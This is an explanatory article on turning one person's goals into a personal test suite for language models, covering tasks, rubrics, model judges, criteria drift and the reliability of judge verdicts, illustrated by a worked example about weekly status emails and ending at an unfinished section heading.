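# Turning one user's goals into a personal test suite: rubrics, examples and criteria drift

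## What a personal test suite contains and why people build one

A personal test suite is a set of tasks, criteria and checkers that one person uses to judge how well language models serve their own goals. A language model is a program that writes text in response to a prompt. People who work with one every day have to decide which to use and, months later, whether it is still a good choice. Companies publish scores on benchmarks, which are standard sets of questions with known answers, and some websites rank models by public vote, but neither measures how well a model handles a particular person's tasks or suits their taste. A personal suite is built to test this, and it can be as small as three prompts in a text file.

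### The parts of a suite

An invented example shows how the parts fit together. Marta runs a small project that is moving a charity's donor records to a new database. Every Friday she pastes her rough notes into a language model and has it write the weekly status email to her director. She suspects that another model would do this better, so she picks three old weeks from her files:

- An ordinary week. Eleven lines of shorthand cover two finished jobs, one late job and a launch date that moved from 14 to 21 March.
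- A bad week. A trial import lost 300 records, and the notes include a sour remark about a colleague that must not reach the director.
- A thin week. There are four lines, one of them just "budget - ask Tom?", which leaves a model plenty of room to pad or invent.

Each of these is a test task, which consists of one input, here a prompt with the notes attached. The model's response is called an output. The same model can return a different output on the next run, so one attempt is weak evidence of how well it does the task. For that reason, *Demystifying evals for AI agents* (2026), a guide for software teams from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, recommends several attempts at each task.

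A criterion is one property that an output should have, stated in words. Marta starts with three wishes that are too vague to test: "short", "accurate" and "sounds like me". "Short" might mean under 150 words, or no longer than the director will read on a phone. "Accurate" clearly rules out a wrong launch date, but it's unclear whether it also rules out an email that leaves out the lost records. She will have to define such details in a rubric, a written set of criteria. She may well change her mind about them once she starts grading, which researchers call criteria drift.

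A checker decides whether an output meets a criterion, and it can be code, a model or Marta herself. Code can count words. A model judge, meaning a language model prompted to score outputs against criteria, can look for claims in the email that the notes don't support. Marta probably has to judge "sounds like me" herself, at least at first. Her verdict on an output is a grade. Marta can use grades to decide directly whether an output meets a criterion, and she also has to compare the other checkers' verdicts with her grades before she trusts them.

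The Anthropic guide describes the trade-offs in much the same terms for professional teams. Code is fast, cheap and repeatable, but it rejects good answers that its author did not foresee. Model judges can grade free-form text, but their verdicts vary from run to run and need calibration against people. Human graders are slow, but they are the standard for the other two. A bad checker can badly distort a score. Claude Opus 4.5 first scored 42% on a benchmark called CORE-Bench, partly because the grading code rejected "96.12" when the expected answer was "96.124991…". After Anthropic fixed the faults and made the software around the model less restrictive, the model scored 95%.

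The last part of the suite is the total score, and the rule for calculating it can change which model wins. Three tasks and three criteria give nine verdicts per model. Suppose model A runs too long on every task but meets the other criteria, while model B writes two perfect emails and fails the third on all three criteria. Each passes six of the nine checks, so they tie. If a task counts only when its output meets every criterion, A scores 0 out of 3 and B scores 2. If accuracy counts double, A gets 9 points out of 12 and B gets 8. No general principle determines which rule is right, so Marta has to decide whether one disastrous email is worse for her than three long ones.

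### Choosing a model and noticing a decline

People use such suites to choose between models and to notice when a model gets worse, and these uses call for different tasks. When Marta chooses between models, she runs the same tasks on each one and compares the results, so a task that every model passes doesn't help her choose. To check whether her usual model has become worse, she runs the same tasks on it every month or so. Tasks it reliably passes are useful here because a new failure is easy to notice. Anthropic makes the same distinction for teams. It says "capability" tests should start with a low pass rate and "regression" tests should stay near 100%, and that tasks can move from the first group to the second as models improve.

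A rough idea of "sounds like me" may be enough for Marta to compare two models in one afternoon, as long as she applies it equally to both. But to compare results from March and September, she must still mean the same thing by it in September.

Quality does sometimes decline, even when the company has not replaced the model. In April 2026 Anthropic published an account of why Claude Code, its programming tool, had become worse for many users. The causes were three changes around the models. One was an instruction to be less wordy, which combined with other prompt changes to make the code worse. The company withdrew it after four days. Staff had begun investigating complaints in early March, but at first they could not tell them apart from normal variation in user feedback, and the company's own tests did not initially reproduce the problems. This is a reason to keep a suite close to one's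 own work, but also not to expect too much of it, since a company with far more tests than Marta missed a real decline for a while.

### What public rankings leave out

For choosing a model, the obvious alternative to a personal test suite is a leaderboard. The best known is Arena, where visitors type a prompt, see answers from two models and vote for one. A statistical method called the Bradley-Terry model turns these votes into a score for each language model, and the gap between two scores predicts how often one model beats the other. *Why Global LLM Leaderboards Are Misleading* (Moondra, Lanka and colleagues, 2026) analysed about 89,000 of these votes on 52 models. Most of the decisive votes cancelled out, because one voter preferred A to B and another preferred B to A. The paper's abstract puts the share at nearly two-thirds and its body at 72%. On the Arena site in May 2026, only 50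 points separated first place from fiftieth. By the usual formula, the top model would beat the fiftieth about 57% of the time (the paper gives 53%), so picking from the top of the list is not far from picking at random.

Votes can cancel out even when people have the same tastes, because Arena tends to pair models of similar strength and close contests split the vote. But Moondra and colleagues found that rankings became much sharper within a single language or language family, which noise alone would not produce. Grouping votes only by type of task helped little. The data do not identify voters, so these findings describe groups, and Portuguese speakers may still disagree with one another.

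Evidence on individuals is weaker. *Personalized Benchmarking* (Gârbacea, Wang and Tan, 2026) ranked models separately for each of 115 people who had voted at least 25 times in an older Arena dataset, then compared each person's ranking with the overall one. On a scale where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation, the average correlation was 0.43 using Elo ratings, a method from chess that updates scores after every contest, and 0.04 using Bradley-Terry scores. The paper interprets this as deep disagreement between individuals and the crowd. Some of the gap must be real disagreement, but the average person had asked only about 59 different questions, spread over 20 models, or roughly six appearances per model. Rankings built on so little data would vary even if everyone had identical tastes, and the large difference between the two methods' results on the same votes also suggests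 that the rankings are unreliable. It is safer to conclude that a public ranking is a poor guide to what one person will prefer, though nobody has measured well how poor it is.

### Where the tasks come from

The best-known personal suite is the one the security researcher Nicholas Carlini described in *My benchmark for large language models* (2024). He turned his past conversations with language models into nearly 100 tests. In one, the model must rewrite a Python function as faster C code. In another, it must identify an obscure file encoding, and several involve one-line shell commands. When a request depended too much on its context to test automatically, he wrote a new question with the same core. The programmer Simon Willison, in *yet-another-applied-llm-benchmark* (2024), counts over 100 tests and says Carlini runs them against new models.

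In one test the model has to write a C program that draws an American flag. Carlini's software extracts the code from the answer, runs it in an isolated container, and asks a second model which flag the resulting image shows. The first model passes if the second model's reply contains "United States" or "USA". This check is simple and rather clever, but it would presumably also accept a flag with 40 stars, which is fine if Carlini only wants a working image file.

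He calls his test suite "a benchmark for me" and does not care whether a model reasons its way to an answer or memorised it. He also refuses to polish his prompts, because he normally just types the question, and a score that depended on careful prompting wouldn't reflect how well the model works for him. Marta should likewise test the prompt she really uses on Fridays, typos included. His checkers are harder for her to reuse, because most of his tests check whether a program runs correctly, which can't be done with an email.

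In *Why you should maintain a personal LLM coding benchmark* (2025), the programmer Edward Yang describes building his own suite on Carlini's software, with a stricter rule for adding tasks. He adds a task only if a leading model has failed it. This keeps the difficulty about right, because he expected the model to succeed and it didn't. The failure also helps him write the checker, since he can turn the way he recognised the bad output into a test. In one case, he asked a model to write a program that converts terminal recordings into plain text, working from the source code of an existing tool that makes animated images. The model got the timing of the frames slightly wrong. Adding an explanation to the prompt fixed this, but Yang left the explanation out of the test because he thinks he shouldn't have to give it.

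Collecting failures is good advice, but a suite works better if it also includes ordinary weeks that went right. If Marta saves only the weeks on which her current model did badly, a rival that is no better will tend to beat it, because the tasks were chosen for the current model's failures and not the rival's. Some of those failures will also have been bad luck, since Yang notes that a second run of the same prompt sometimes passes. A suite of failures also can't do much to reveal a decline, because the current model starts near zero on it.

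Anthropic's guide suggests that a team start with 20 to 50 simple tasks drawn from real failures. It also says a suite should include cases where a behaviour is wanted and cases where it isn't, which applies equally to one person's suite. If all of Marta's tasks reward leaving things out, she will favour a model that omits the lost records as well as the sour remark.

### Vibe-testing

Most people who test models do it much less formally, by trying a few prompts and seeing how the answers feel, a habit known as vibe-testing. *From Feelings to Metrics* (Itzhak, Stanovsky and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 51 volunteers about this habit, and 82% said they had vibe-tested a model. Of those who answered a further question, 86% had come across a model that felt significantly better or worse than its published scores. The most common method was to try tasks from one's own work (74%), followed by comparing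 outputs from different models (65%). Correctness was the most common criterion (92%), well ahead of clarity (59%) and fit with one's workflow (41%).

These numbers are weak evidence about the general public, because the respondents were recruited on social media, nearly all were technical, and 92% were daily users. It is also easy to say yes to a question that begins "Have you ever". When asked how closely their personal impressions matched benchmark results, half of those who answered chose a point above the middle of the scale. Most of these people seem to have run into a mismatch at some point, but not to face one every day.

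The figure that matters most for a personal suite is that only 10% had a consistent set of prompts for trying out a new model, while 35% had a partly consistent set and 51% improvised. Improvised prompts can be enough for a first impression, but they don't help users notice a decline because there is no fixed set to run again.

Itzhak and colleagues also collected 40 public comparisons of models from YouTube, Reddit, blogs and news sites. Language models extracted the tests and the reasons people gave for their judgements, and the researchers checked and corrected the results by hand. Because they selected comparisons that contained a concrete test and a subjective judgement, the collection shows what such testing looks like but not how common it is. They used the collection and the survey to distinguish what people test from how they judge the responses. Tests vary in the type of task, its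 difficulty, how much the prompt leaves unsaid and how tight its constraints are. The criteria for judging responses include correctness, clarity, tone, mental effort for the reader and fit with the user's workflow.

The distinction is useful because people tend to personalise either the inputs or the judging criteria and forget the other. Marta chose the thin week as an input to test what a model does when the notes leave things out. "Sounds like me" is one of her criteria for judging the output. The list of judging dimensions adds another that she had not thought to write down, whether she can send the email without editing it.

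### An experiment with simulated users

Itzhak and colleagues automated the process for programming tasks to see whether personalising both the prompts and the judging changes which model wins. They wrote four user profiles. One was a beginner, a student with limited Python, mainly for statistics courses, who wanted clear and well-explained code. A language model rewrote 100 short problems from MBPP+, a benchmark of Python exercises, as each user might have put them. Two models answered every version, and model judges compared the answers from that user's point of view. If only one answer passed the benchmark's tests, it won. Otherwise the winner depended on the judges' verdicts on qualities such as clarity and tone, weighted by the profile. As a control, the researchers also used rewrites that changed the wording without adding anything about the user.

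One of the pairs was GPT-5.1, then a leading OpenAI model, against GPT-OSS-20B, a much smaller one from the same company. These are the shares of comparisons that GPT-5.1 won:

| Profile | Original prompts | Personalised prompts | Control rewrites |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beginner | 0.03 | 0.77 | 0.06 |
| Intermediate | 0.01 | 0.55 | 0.02 |
| Researcher | 0.08 | 0.43 | 0.10 |
| Advanced | 0.91 | 0.58 | 0.93 |

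For the beginner, the bigger model, GPT-5.1, went from losing almost every comparison to winning three in four, while rewording alone had almost no effect. Both models solved roughly 94% of the original problems, so the judges were mostly comparing style. GPT-5.1 usually gave terse solutions, while GPT-OSS-20B explained things like a tutor. The original prompts didn't indicate that a beginner was asking, but the judges had that information and favoured GPT-OSS-20B.

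The personalised prompts removed that handicap. In one published example, an 18-word request became about 180 words, with instructions to explain everything in basic Python, put a short explanation before each block of code and suggest small experiments. That prompt largely tests how well a model follows instructions. The gap also narrowed for the advanced profile, from 0.91 to 0.58, which makes sense because both models now had a description of the style to aim for. Length probably doesn't explain the whole effect, since adding just one to three words, such as "simple", raised the beginner figure from 0.03 to 0.16. For Marta, this means a model can lose because it writes badly or because she never told it what she wanted, and she should know which of the two she is testing.

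The judges behind the 0.77 were GPT-5.1, GPT-OSS-20B and Qwen3-14B, and two of them were also among the models being compared. With those two excluded, the figure was 0.72, and on a second benchmark with the full panel it was 0.60. When a different model wrote the personalised prompts and GPT-5.1 was not a judge, it fell to 0.40. That is still far above GPT-5.1's 0.04 on the original prompts, but it is no longer a win in most comparisons. The large shift towards GPT-5.1 therefore looks solid, but whether it wins most comparisons depends on who writes the prompts and who judges.

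Only six graduate students checked the model judges, making 12 comparisons each from a pool of 32 items, none of which involved GPT-5.1 against GPT-OSS-20B. They agreed with the judges about 89% of the time on original prompts but only 50% on the eight personalised prompts, where they agreed with one another just 40% of the time. They found the long answers exhausting and sometimes skimmed. The researchers reasonably call this part inconclusive, but it leaves the condition that produced the headline result without human support.

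Even if the students had agreed perfectly, they were still guessing what a beginner would like. The same invented profile shaped the prompts and set the standard for judging them, so no one could object that a beginner doesn't want small experiments after every answer. A real user can object, and can also care about things that no profile mentions. Itzhak and colleagues came closer to real users by basing two profiles on public material: a learner's Reddit posts and the programming YouTube channel Fireship. On 25 problems, GPT-5.1's share of wins rose from 0.04 to 0.68 for the first profile and from 0.28 to 0.53 for the second. Models judged those comparisons too, and neither the learner nor anyone at Fireship graded an answer.

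## Writing a rubric and having a model apply it

A rubric can be a simple list of yes-or-no criteria. "The email gives the launch date as 21 March" applies only to Marta's ordinary week, while "the email contains no criticism of a colleague" applies to every week. For qualities that come in degrees, a rubric can describe several levels. Marta might give "sounds like me" three levels: 1 if she would rewrite most of the email, 2 if she would change a few phrases, and 3 if she would send it untouched. The descriptions matter because an instruction like "rate the tone from 1 to 5" leaves the judge to decide what a 3 means.

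A rubric with several criteria also needs a way to add them up. Bai, Muller and colleagues (2026), in *iRULER*, describe a rubric-writing tool that uses a weighted average:

total = (w₁s₁ + w₂s₂ + … + wₙsₙ) / L

Here, s is the level an output reaches on a criterion, w is the criterion's weight in percent, and L is the number of levels. An essay that reaches levels 3, 2, 3 and 3 out of 5, on criteria weighted 25, 20, 30 and 25, scores 56 out of 100. Because the lowest level is 1, the worst possible essay gets 20 points on a five-level rubric and 33 on a three-level one, so totals from rubrics with different numbers of levels are not comparable.

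Rubrics can also contain exclusions, which are things that must not appear, and examples of text that passes or fails. Exclusions work poorly in a weighted average, because correct dates and a pleasant tone could make up for a sour remark about a colleague. Marta might decide that an email with such a remark scores zero, even if it meets every other criterion.

### Three drafts of "short"

Marta's wish for a short email needs several attempts before anyone else could apply it.

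- **Draft 1:** "The director can read the email on a phone without scrolling." This settles whom the email should be short for. It doesn't settle the length, because phones and font sizes differ and a judge can't see the director's screen.
- **Draft 2:** "The body has at most 150 words, not counting the subject line, greeting and sign-off." Now the limit is clear, and so is which words count towards it. But in the thin week a model could stretch four lines of notes into 148 words of filler and pass.
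- **Draft 3:** Marta keeps the word limit and adds a separate criterion: "Every sentence in the body tells the director something from the notes that no earlier sentence has told. 'The team continues to make good progress' fails." This settles whether "short" means few words or no padding. She wants both.

Marta keeps length and filler as separate criteria because a combined "fail" wouldn't show whether the email was too long or padded. Separating them also lets code count the words while a model or Marta looks for filler. An email could still meet both criteria by leaving out the lost records, but that fault belongs under "accurate", where it lowers the score only once. The 150-word limit may be too low for a bad week, which she will probably notice only when she reads some emails.

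### What the judge receives

*Rubric Judgments Lack Uncertainty* (2026) contains a typical prompt for a model judge. The judge gets the user's original request, the response and a single criterion, and returns a 1 or a 0 with a short reason. The prompt also clarifies some points that criteria often leave open: "exactly" does not mean "at least", a criterion that forbids something passes only if the thing is absent, and the judge should go by meaning, not keywords. A similar prompt in *Not All Criteria Matter* (2026) adds that partial satisfaction counts as a fail. Marta also has to decide whether partial satisfaction fails, for instance when an email says that the import went wrong but doesn't mention the 300 lost records. Her judge also needs that week's notes to check the facts against.

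A judge can take one criterion per call or the whole rubric at once. In *RUBRICEVAL*, Pan, Lin and colleagues (2026) compared the two on a benchmark of 3,486 cases, each a judgment of whether a response meets one criterion. They measured balanced accuracy, which averages a judge's accuracy on met and unmet criteria, so guessing gets 50%. On a sample of the cases, GPT-4.1 reached 82% with one criterion per call and 70% with the whole list. The benchmark exaggerates this gap because it includes only criteria on which four judges had disagreed while reading the whole list.

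Better evidence comes from *Quantifying the Statistical Effect of Rubric Modifications on Human-Autorater Agreement* (Huynh, Shelby and colleagues, 2026), which compared model judges with human graders. It measured agreement with Kendall's τ, which is 1 when two graders rank all outputs in the same order and about 0 when their rankings are unrelated. On a dataset about following instructions, GPT-4o's agreement with people was 0.46 when it answered each rubric question in a separate call and 0.17 when it answered them all in one call, because it then leaned heavily towards "yes". On student essays the difference was small and sometimes favoured the single call.

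People have a similar weakness, the halo effect, in which a good or bad first impression affects every later rating. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) gives the halo effect as its reason for using separate calls. *Mitigating Rubric Interference in LLM Judges via On-Policy Self-Distillation* (2026) describes how a verdict on one criterion changes with the other criteria in the prompt, even though the response stays the same. Separate calls cost more, but with nine verdicts per model Marta would hardly notice.

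The evidence is mixed on whether the judge should explain itself before it decides. Pan and colleagues found that asking for a rationale first raised GPT-4.1's accuracy by about 7 points. In *Agreement Without Alignment*, Han and Kim (2026) tested five newer judges on HealthBench, a set of medical conversations with criteria written by doctors. Agreement with doctors was lower with the benchmark's official grading prompt, which asks for an explanation first, than with a prompt that asked only for a score (0.62 against 0.68, where 1 is perfect agreement). The two prompts may differ in other ways, so this doesn't show that asking for an explanation lowered agreement. An explanation is still useful to Marta because it can show her how the judge misread a criterion.

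The choice of judge can matter more than any of this. When Pan and colleagues had three models grade the same responses against whole lists without rationales, GPT-5.1 passed 55% and GPT-4o passed 80%. With separate calls and rationales, the pass rates ranged from 62% to 74%. Marta should therefore record which model did the judging, since a new version may apply the same rubric differently.

### Scores or comparisons

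A judge can score one output at a time, as above, or read two and pick the better one. *EvalAssist* (Ashktorab, Johnson and colleagues, 2025) presents an IBM tool that supports both methods. To score an output, the judge model first writes a free-form assessment. The tool then calculates the probability that the model would write each permitted answer next, such as "Yes" or "No", and takes the most probable one. To compare outputs, the model judges every possible pair, and the tool ranks the outputs by their share of wins. Ranking n outputs takes n(n − 1)/2 comparisons, so five models would need ten for each of Marta's test tasks.

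EvalAssist also repeats each judgment with the options in a different order and flags any verdict that changes. This is a sensible precaution. *From Rubrics to Reliable Scores* (2026) cites studies in which judges changed their preference when researchers swapped the two answers or reworded the instructions without changing their meaning.

Comparisons work well for a one-time choice between two models. They are less useful for noticing a decline, because "B is better than A" doesn't show whether either is good enough to send. Marta could detect a decline by saving the March emails and having the judge compare September's with them.

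If Marta uses scores, she has to check the total as well as the separate verdicts. In the instruction-following data that Huynh and colleagues used, three experts gave each output an overall score from 1 to 5 and answered detailed yes-or-no questions about it. The ranking by overall score and the ranking by share of "yes" answers had a rank correlation (τ) of only 0.53. The same experts gave both kinds of grade, so different tastes can't explain the gap. The share counts every question equally, but people give some questions more weight when they form an overall view. Marta can check for this mismatch by giving each email an overall grade before she looks at its total. If her favourite email repeatedly gets a lower total than another, her weights are probably wrong.

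### Tools for writing and revising criteria

Several research tools help people revise their criteria while they look at outputs. Ashktorab and colleagues report that developers used EvalLM, an early example from 2024, to refine a prompt together with the criteria for judging the prompt's outputs, and that they often thought of new criteria as they worked. EvalAssist covers only the criteria, not the prompt-writing.

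Ashktorab and colleagues tested EvalAssist with 15 IBM employees experienced in evaluating models. Each wrote criteria for news summaries, answers from a staff help chatbot and an invitation to the office Christmas party, once for scoring and once for comparison, and kept revising until satisfied. With scoring, the most common revision was to make a definition more specific (37%), followed by switching judge models (18%). Participants ran slightly more evaluations per task with scoring than with comparison, and found the explanations from scoring more helpful. The extra runs don't necessarily mean better criteria, since a criterion that works badly also needs more revisions.

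Participants who judged whether the invitation was "inclusive" disagreed about what the word meant. Some wanted the invitation to name Christmas, Hanukkah, Kwanzaa and Diwali, while others wanted it to avoid mentioning any culture. One thought of money and wanted gifts to stay under $40. An email that lists the four holidays meets the first standard but fails the second, so a judge that has only the word "inclusive" must pick a standard itself.

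Some participants also changed their verdicts. One said that the judge "was more accurate than me on my own faithfulness metric". This can be useful, because people overlook things, but it also means that a person and a judge can agree because the person gave way. Switching judges until one agrees has a similar problem, especially when there are only a few outputs to compare. Marta should write down her grades before she sees the judge's.

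A judge is easier to check when it links its verdict to particular words. *EVALET* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) presents a tool of the same name that picks out the fragments of an output that bear on a criterion, labels what each one does, and marks it as good or bad. In the paper's example, a model explains immune cells to a young child and writes that the cells shoot "special microscopic guns". The phrase counts in the text's favour on engagement but against it on age-appropriateness. Ten practitioners used both Evalet and a version that gave only overall scores with justifications. With Evalet, they found 48% more cases in which the judge was inconsistent or disagreed with them. With overall scores, they often stopped relying on the judge and read the outputs themselves.

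The study was small, and finding more errors doesn't mean there are fewer of them. Evalet's score, the share of good fragments, would also suit Marta badly, because an email with nine good fragments and one insult would get 90%. She can still use the main idea without the software by telling the judge to quote the sentence it based each verdict on.

iRULER gives feedback on the rubric as well. It scores a user's rubric against a "rubric of rubrics", which asks whether the criteria suit the task, whether the levels are distinct and whether the wording is descriptive. The user can then ask why the rubric got its score and see an improved version. In one experiment, 36 people, mostly students, wrote rubrics from scratch for advertising copy and public speaking. The 12 who had iRULER ended with an average score of 86 out of 100. Those who saw only the scores for each criterion reached 80, and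 those who got a general comment reached 78.

A language model awarded those scores using the same rubric of rubrics that iRULER had shown its users, so those users had already seen the criteria by which their work was judged. A more general model-written score also favoured iRULER (83 against 77 for both other groups), but nobody tested whether the rubrics led to better grading. Bai and colleagues checked their model's scores against those of two writing tutors and found close agreement, but only for essays in a separate experiment, in which 48 students revised texts with a ready-made rubric.

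Models may also be unable to recognise a badly written criterion. *Are We Grading Properly?* (2026) had five models look for faults in medical criteria. The models mostly agreed on whether a response met a criterion, but hardly at all on which criteria were faulty. For example, they flagged between 2% and 42% of the criteria as open to gaming, depending on the model.

The most useful part of iRULER may be that people can apply a rubric to a text as soon as they write it, then revise it. Six people did this in a smaller trial. One found that "organisation" also measured grammar, and narrowed it to structure. The six averaged about two rounds of revision before they were satisfied.

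### Whether verdicts follow the criterion

A clear criterion is useful only if the judge's verdict depends on it. In *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge*, Bagaria, Sundaram and colleagues tested whether it does in September 2026. They took 1,000 HealthBench conversations with a response from Gemma or LLaMA, two families of open models, and had another model rewrite one criterion for each so that it required the opposite. The response stayed the same, so the verdict should have flipped, but it did in only 16.8% of cases for Gemma's responses and 32.2% for LLaMA's.

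Nearly all of these failures were of one kind. For Gemma's responses, the judge marked both versions "not met" in 824 cases and both "met" in only 8. Marking both "not met" is sometimes correct. Suppose a criterion reads "advises the patient to see a doctor this week" and its reverse reads "advises the patient not to see a doctor this week". A response that never mentions doctors meets neither. The researchers checked by hand that the meanings were reversed, but the test also needs every response to meet exactly one of the two, which is much harder to guarantee.

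A companion experiment avoids most of this problem by keeping the criterion and changing the response. A model wrote one response meant to meet the criterion and one meant to break it, and the judge graded each separately. It graded both correctly in 186 of 493 pairs (38%) and both incorrectly in 88, and it gave both responses the same verdict in the other 219. Tossing a coin for each response would get both right in 25% of pairs. The judge's result is poor, even though some responses may not have met or broken the criterion as intended.

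The judge in both experiments was Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small and fairly old open model. Gemma and LLaMA only supplied responses. On the easier part of the RUBRICEVAL benchmark, the same Qwen model scores 65%, while GPT-4o scores 84% and two larger open models score about 90%. Bagaria and colleagues write that model capacity is not the problem, but they used only one judge, so they could not test that. The figures are a good reason not to use a very small model as a judge, but they are weak evidence about how well a leading one would judge.

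Nobody seems to have published the same test on stronger judges. *What Do Compliance Detectors Read?* (2026) comes close. It tests whether verdicts change when the rule does. Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash did worse than a small Llama model, and GPT-4o nearly matched that model only when the prompt included an example. The paper calls the task confounded, so these results don't settle much either.

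A study of a different kind of reversal does include a recent model. In *Rubric Semantics or Numerical Priors?*, Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026) kept the description of every level and reversed only the numbers, so that "5 = excellent" became "1 = excellent". A judge that goes by the descriptions should still give the same assessment. Judges also vary when they repeat a task, so the researchers measured that variation as a baseline. The table shows how often each of two of the seven judges repeated its own assessment.

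| Judge and material | Same rubric, run twice | Numbers reversed |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini, news summaries, 5 levels | 90% | 65% |
| GPT-5.4, news summaries, 5 levels | 86% | 82% |
| GPT-5.4, conversations, 10 levels | 74% | 59% |

Reversal caused a drop of more than two percentage points in 30 of the 35 combinations of judge and benchmark. GPT-5.4 dropped only about four points on the summaries, so it was mostly following the descriptions there. On the ten-level scale, it often gave a different score even when nothing had changed. Exact matches are rarer with more levels, but Marta has no use for distinctions that the judge can't reproduce. She should probably keep to yes-or-no criteria or a few well-described levels, with higher numbers meaning better.

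Strong judges also make mistakes that no scale would fix. In *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (2026), for example, Claude Opus 4.7 failed an answer for not calling a safeguard necessary, although the criterion didn't require the word, and GPT-5.4 passed code that was supposed to merge similar tests because it noticed some merged tests and overlooked those left unmerged. These examples don't show how common such errors are. *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) gives a rough idea of the rate. It compared Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro on 454 HealthBench criteria, and all three gave the same verdict on 81.5%. On the other 18.5%, at least one model was wrong, unless the criterion had no clear answer.

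Prohibitions need particular care, because a judge can reason correctly about one and still record the wrong result. One HealthBench criterion tells the judge to fail a response that asks the user follow-up questions, and to mark the criterion as "met" if the response asks none. Before their main experiment, Han and Kim gave their judges a response made up entirely of follow-up questions. Claude Haiku 4.5 explained correctly that the response should fail, but then marked the criterion as met. GPT-6 Luna, a small OpenAI model, made the same mistake on its lowest reasoning setting. The judges had to turn "yes, it asks questions" into "no, it fails" and then into a value for "met", which gave them two chances to get it wrong. Marta can avoid this by asking a plain question, "Does the email criticise a colleague?", and having her scoring rule count "yes" as a fail.

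She can also run her own small reversal test. She adds the sour remark from her notes to an email that the judge passed, and checks that the verdict changes. Then she deletes the launch date from another passing email and checks again. She will learn more about her own judge and criteria from ten minutes of this than from the 16.8% figure.

### When judges agree with each other

Judges may disagree about a criterion because its wording is unclear. Han and Kim tested whether a model could find and repair such wording without any human grades. They fixed their hypotheses and methods in their own dated protocol before running the study in October 2026. Claude Opus 5.5 split existing rubrics into smaller criteria, which five judges from three companies applied to a set of practice items. Claude then rewrote the criteria on which the judges disagreed most, using the disputed items and the judges'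 reasons, and added examples on which all five judges had agreed. As a control, it edited the same number of other criteria in the same way.

One of the three datasets was SummEval, in which experts had rated news summaries. Agreement among the judges rose there from 0.577 to 0.646 on Krippendorff's α, where 0 is chance and 1 is complete agreement. The control edits produced almost none of this gain, so it mattered which criteria Claude rewrote. But there was no sign of a similar improvement in the judges' agreement with the experts. That agreement, measured by Kendall's τ, changed by −0.007, with a 95% interval from −0.037 to 0.021, so a small gain or loss is possible. On HealthBench and a dataset of casual conversations, neither kind of agreement clearly changed.

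Han and Kim have a plausible explanation. An unclear criterion has several readings, and a rewrite picks one of them. All the judges can then apply that reading, but the procedure doesn't show whether the human graders had it in mind. For the Christmas invitation, a model could define "inclusive" as naming at least four holidays. The judges would then agree almost perfectly, but the participants who wanted no culture mentioned would be worse off than before.

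Marta has an advantage over this procedure because she wrote the rubric and can say which reading she meant. Disagreement between judges is still a cheap way to find the criteria that need her attention. The study made 129,770 requests to judges for about $237, or less than a fifth of a cent each, so she can afford to run two or three judges on every email. When the judges disagree, she should decide the case herself and then rewrite the criterion to match.

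After that she needs to compare the judge's verdicts with her own grades, preferably on emails that she didn't use while rewriting. *PReMISE* (2026), which proposes a way to audit rubrics, tests whether a judge predicts people's preferences better with the rubric than without it. Marta could run her judge once with the full rubric and once with only the question "Would this person send this email?" If the rubric doesn't bring the verdicts closer to her grades, the careful wording hasn't helped. A few dozen grades will give only a rough answer, although statistical methods can use such grades to correct a judge's overall score.

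### Edits that help

Adding examples has the best evidence, with some conditions. Huynh and colleagues gave GPT-4o an essay rubric edited to include extra context and three sample essays (one good, one middling and one poor), and had it judge each criterion in a separate call. On every criterion, its scores agreed better with human graders' than when it applied the original rubric in a single call. For word choice on one essay question, agreement (τ) rose from 0.44 to 0.55, but for content on another question it barely moved, from 0.696 to 0.698. Because the examples and extra context were added together, it is hard to say how much the examples contributed. Llama-3.1-70B, also tested as a judge, gained less, and on a few criteria it did slightly worse than it had with the original rubric and separate calls.

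On the instruction-following data, adding examples to the detailed questions made almost no difference when GPT-4o answered each question separately (0.464 without examples, 0.471 with them). A likely reason is that these examples came from other instructions with other criteria, whereas each sample essay answered the same question as the essay under review. An old status email with Marta's verdict on it should therefore be more useful to her judge than a model answer from a guide to business writing.

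It may also help to say why an example passed or failed. The original rubrics for overall essay quality came with between 10 and 18 sample essays, and Huynh and colleagues cut these to three. GPT-4o's agreement with people then fell on the two questions whose samples had included explanations of their scores, from 0.44 to 0.39 on one and only marginally on the other. It rose slightly on the question whose samples had no explanations. Three questions are too few to prove that explanations help, and the rubrics differed in other ways too, but adding a reason takes little effort. "Fails, because the director already knows that the team is working hard" gives a judge more information than "fails", and it will also be useful to Marta when she reopens the rubric in September. She may also find it easier to collect such verdicts and reasons first and let a model infer the rubric from them.

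## Inferring criteria from grades, comments and past work

Marta can tell within seconds that an email doesn't sound like her, but she would struggle to write down why. Writing a criterion is harder than reacting to an email in front of her, because she has to imagine how future emails might go wrong and find words that a judge will read as she does. Even people with practice get stuck. In *Who's Keeping Score?*, Chopra, Shankar and colleagues (2026) watched 12 people who used model judges at work try to correct a model's scores for essays, CVs and similar material by typing instructions. One said "I don't know how to phrase this", and another wondered whether a list of criteria could ever be complete. The participants mostly discovered their criteria while reading, rather than starting with a full list.

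Marta can therefore start from her reactions, or from emails she has already written, and have a model propose criteria that would explain them.

### What each kind of evidence shows

A thumbs-down shows that something is wrong with an email, but not what or where. If Marta rejects a 200-word email with a stiff greeting and a background section, a model can't tell whether she objected to the length, the greeting, the background section or something else. Having her choose between two emails narrows the possibilities a little, because features they share can't explain her choice, but both emails may still be bad.

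A comment such as "he already knows this", attached to one sentence, identifies the sentence and Marta's objection to it. Comments are the richest evidence for their length, although the reason people give isn't always their actual reason. An edit shows which words she changed and what she would rather have. If she deletes a sentence, the edit doesn't show whether it was false, familiar or too long, and she may have left other sentences alone because they were good or because she was in a hurry. Her old emails are plentiful and take her no effort to collect, but they include no rejected versions, so they show how she writes but not what she would object to.

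Bare grades are much more useful when there is already a draft rubric to correct. In *Rubrics Carry the Standard* (Asgari, Ying and colleagues, 2026), a model wrote checks for reports on security weaknesses in invented cloud systems. A report had to pass every check, and only 6% of the correct reports did. The researchers then showed the model 36 reports, each with a pass or fail label and the judge's answer to every check. If a report labeled "pass" had failed three checks, those three were suspect. After one revision, the rubric passed about 80% of correct reports, and 75% of those on systems that none of the labeled reports covered. The model had inferred, for instance, that a report didn't need to recommend fixes.

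Those labels were correct by design, and a busy person's grades won't always be correct. Still, it makes sense for Marta to write a rough rubric first, even one she doesn't trust, and then use her grades to find where it is wrong.

### Four emails and two explanations

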